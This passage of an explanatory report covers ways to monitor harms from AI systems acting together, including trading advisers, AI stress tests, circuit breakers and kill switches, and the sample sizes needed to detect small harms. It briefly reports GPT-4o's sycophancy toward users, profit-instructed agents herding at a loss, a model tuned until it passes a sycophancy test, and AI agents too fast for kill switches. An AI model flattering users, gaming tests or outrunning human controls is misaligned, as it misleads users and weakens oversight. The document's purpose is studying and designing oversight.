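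Let each client's net trade for the day be a number z, scaled so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. Let S be the sum of z over all N clients. If r is the average correlation between two clients' trades, then

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)r.

This is the same arithmetic as for the 100 systems trading one stock, but a supervisor can work it in reverse. By averaging S² over many days, the supervisor can estimate r without seeing any client's trades:

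1. Each advice platform scales its clients' trades, limits the extreme ones and adds them up.
2. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation combines the platforms' totals without revealing any single platform's figure.
3. The system adds random noise to the result to protect individual clients. The supervisor knows the noise's variance and subtracts it from the average of S².

In Kohli's test with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise typically changed the estimate by only 0.2%. The number of days matters more. Under simple assumptions, the typical error is about √(2/T) for T days of data, which is 4% for five years but 45% for ten days. Crises are the most important periods to measure, but they are short, so the estimate will be least accurate for them.

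Correlation between clients' trades was also a poor warning sign. When Kohli used the first half of each simulated economy to forecast large falls in the second half, this correlation explained about 1% of the variation, while an index built from market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and the size of swings in total automated trading explained 56%. The same private channel could carry the total trading figure this index needs.

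Another approach requires access to AI models instead of trading records. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes giving different models the same market scenarios and fitting a formula that predicts each model's action from the visible facts. The part of the action that the formula fails to predict is that model's own contribution. A high correlation between two models' contributions means they depart from the formula in the same way. This method would miss any loss limits that firms add afterwards, and automatic rules of that kind drove the market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation.

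### Simulated markets and automatic halts

The Bank of England has run stress simulations in several rounds to study how financial firms behave as they learn what others have done. Project Logos, its herding simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, put language-model agents in the same situation. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said such work could also explore whether agents' objectives could include public goals.

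Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for stress tests specific to AI. In her April letter, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was working AI scenarios into its existing programme.

The results of a simulation depend on the instructions its agents receive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, although they missed most of these opportunities. They also followed the crowd at a loss more often than agents without that instruction. A central bank that tested only unmodified models might therefore underestimate herding among the versions that firms use.

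Automatic trading halts don't require anyone to predict or explain a crash. American exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers respond to prices, so much of the selling has already happened by the time they trigger. The crash of May 2010 never reached the threshold in force at the time, which was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

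Kohli tested a halt triggered by trading volume instead. When automated advisers' trades exceeded 20% of daily volume, the halt capped them at 10%. Used alone, it reduced the advisers' worst effect on the market by 35% and was active on about 15% of days. It was active on only 0.7% of days once clients also had varied risk settings and the advisers spread out their trades. In practice, the halt would need a reliable way to identify automated advisers' trades.

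Breeden has asked whether markets need a similar guardrail for AI that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design. Members of an expert group convened by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority had doubts about such controls, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). AI agents may act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, and a switch that shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system.

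A badly designed trading halt can increase selling, because investors rush to sell before it triggers. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators suspended it that week.

### How many cases it takes to notice a small harm

Suppose 1.0% of the grocery chain's warehouse workers normally get hurt in a month, and the chain wants to know whether its ordering system raises this to 1.2%. It runs the new system in some warehouses and the old one in others. It wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two systems are equally safe. The number of workers needed in each group is roughly

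n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.010, p₂ is 0.012, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the false-alarm rate and the power. The answer is about 43,000.

With 43,000 workers in each group, the chain would expect 430 injuries under the old system and 516 under the new one, a difference of 86. Chance typically moves the observed difference up or down by about 31, so the test flags a difference only if it exceeds about 60. If the true difference is 86, the observed difference will exceed 60 about four times in five.

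Larger effects are much easier to find:

| Rate of harm rises from 1.0% to | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 10% | about 100 |

If the chain buys from 200 dairies and tries the new system on half of them, the smallest rise in closures it can reliably detect is from 1% to about 10%, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. The trial would probably miss a doubling of the closure rate.

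A firm with hundreds of thousands of workers has enough cases to detect a small rise in its injury rate. But among the 423,000 employees in Amazon's Project Soteria data, a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would mean about 850 more people hurt. A firm that follows Neth's advice to stop as soon as things get worse overall could therefore injure many people before it had good evidence that it should stop.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but workers in one warehouse share a manager, a building and a flu season. If whole warehouses of 500 people switch systems together, and injuries within a warehouse have a correlation of just 0.01, the chain needs to monitor about six times as many workers.

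If a chain switches all its warehouses to the system on the same day, it has no comparison group. If injuries then rise in December, the chain can't tell whether they rose because the system orders more deliveries or because December is busy, however many workers it monitors.

### What slower releases and outside access can fix

Defenders of monitoring can reply that many of these limits come from how firms introduce systems and who sees the results. A firm that introduces its system in a few warehouses at a time can compare them with the others, and exposes fewer people if something goes wrong. Independent measures also help, as when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' risk scores with how ill they were instead of how much their care cost.

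Outsiders may be able to get access without the designer's cooperation. Obermeyer's group worked with a hospital that used the algorithm, and could finish its audit without speaking to the manufacturer. Similarly, dairies that supply the same chains could pool their delivery bills and accounts to see a pattern that no chain can see alone.

Goodhart's law applies to independent measures too. If OpenAI's engineers adjusted a model until it passed a sycophancy test, the pass would be weaker evidence of how the model treats users. A firm can keep some measures out of training and tuning, but those measures cover only harms that somebody has thought of.

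Staged roll-outs don't solve the problem of many systems acting together either. If five chains move to daily deliveries one after another, and the dairy they share can absorb the extra cost from only four, the first four trials will show no harm. The dairy fails when the fifth chain switches, even though the earlier trials were accurate at the time. In finance, a supervisor can't run half of a connected market with AI traders and half without, then compare how the halves behave in a crash.

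Delayed effects are the hardest limit on monitoring to overcome without giving up some of the system's benefit. In its first statement on the update, which a user copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A dairy might survive on its cash reserves for two years before closing, so it would still be in business at the end of a three-month trial. The chain could keep the trial small for two years and check the dairies' reserves in the meantime, but it would lose most of the savings from daily deliveries during that period, and its rivals might not wait.
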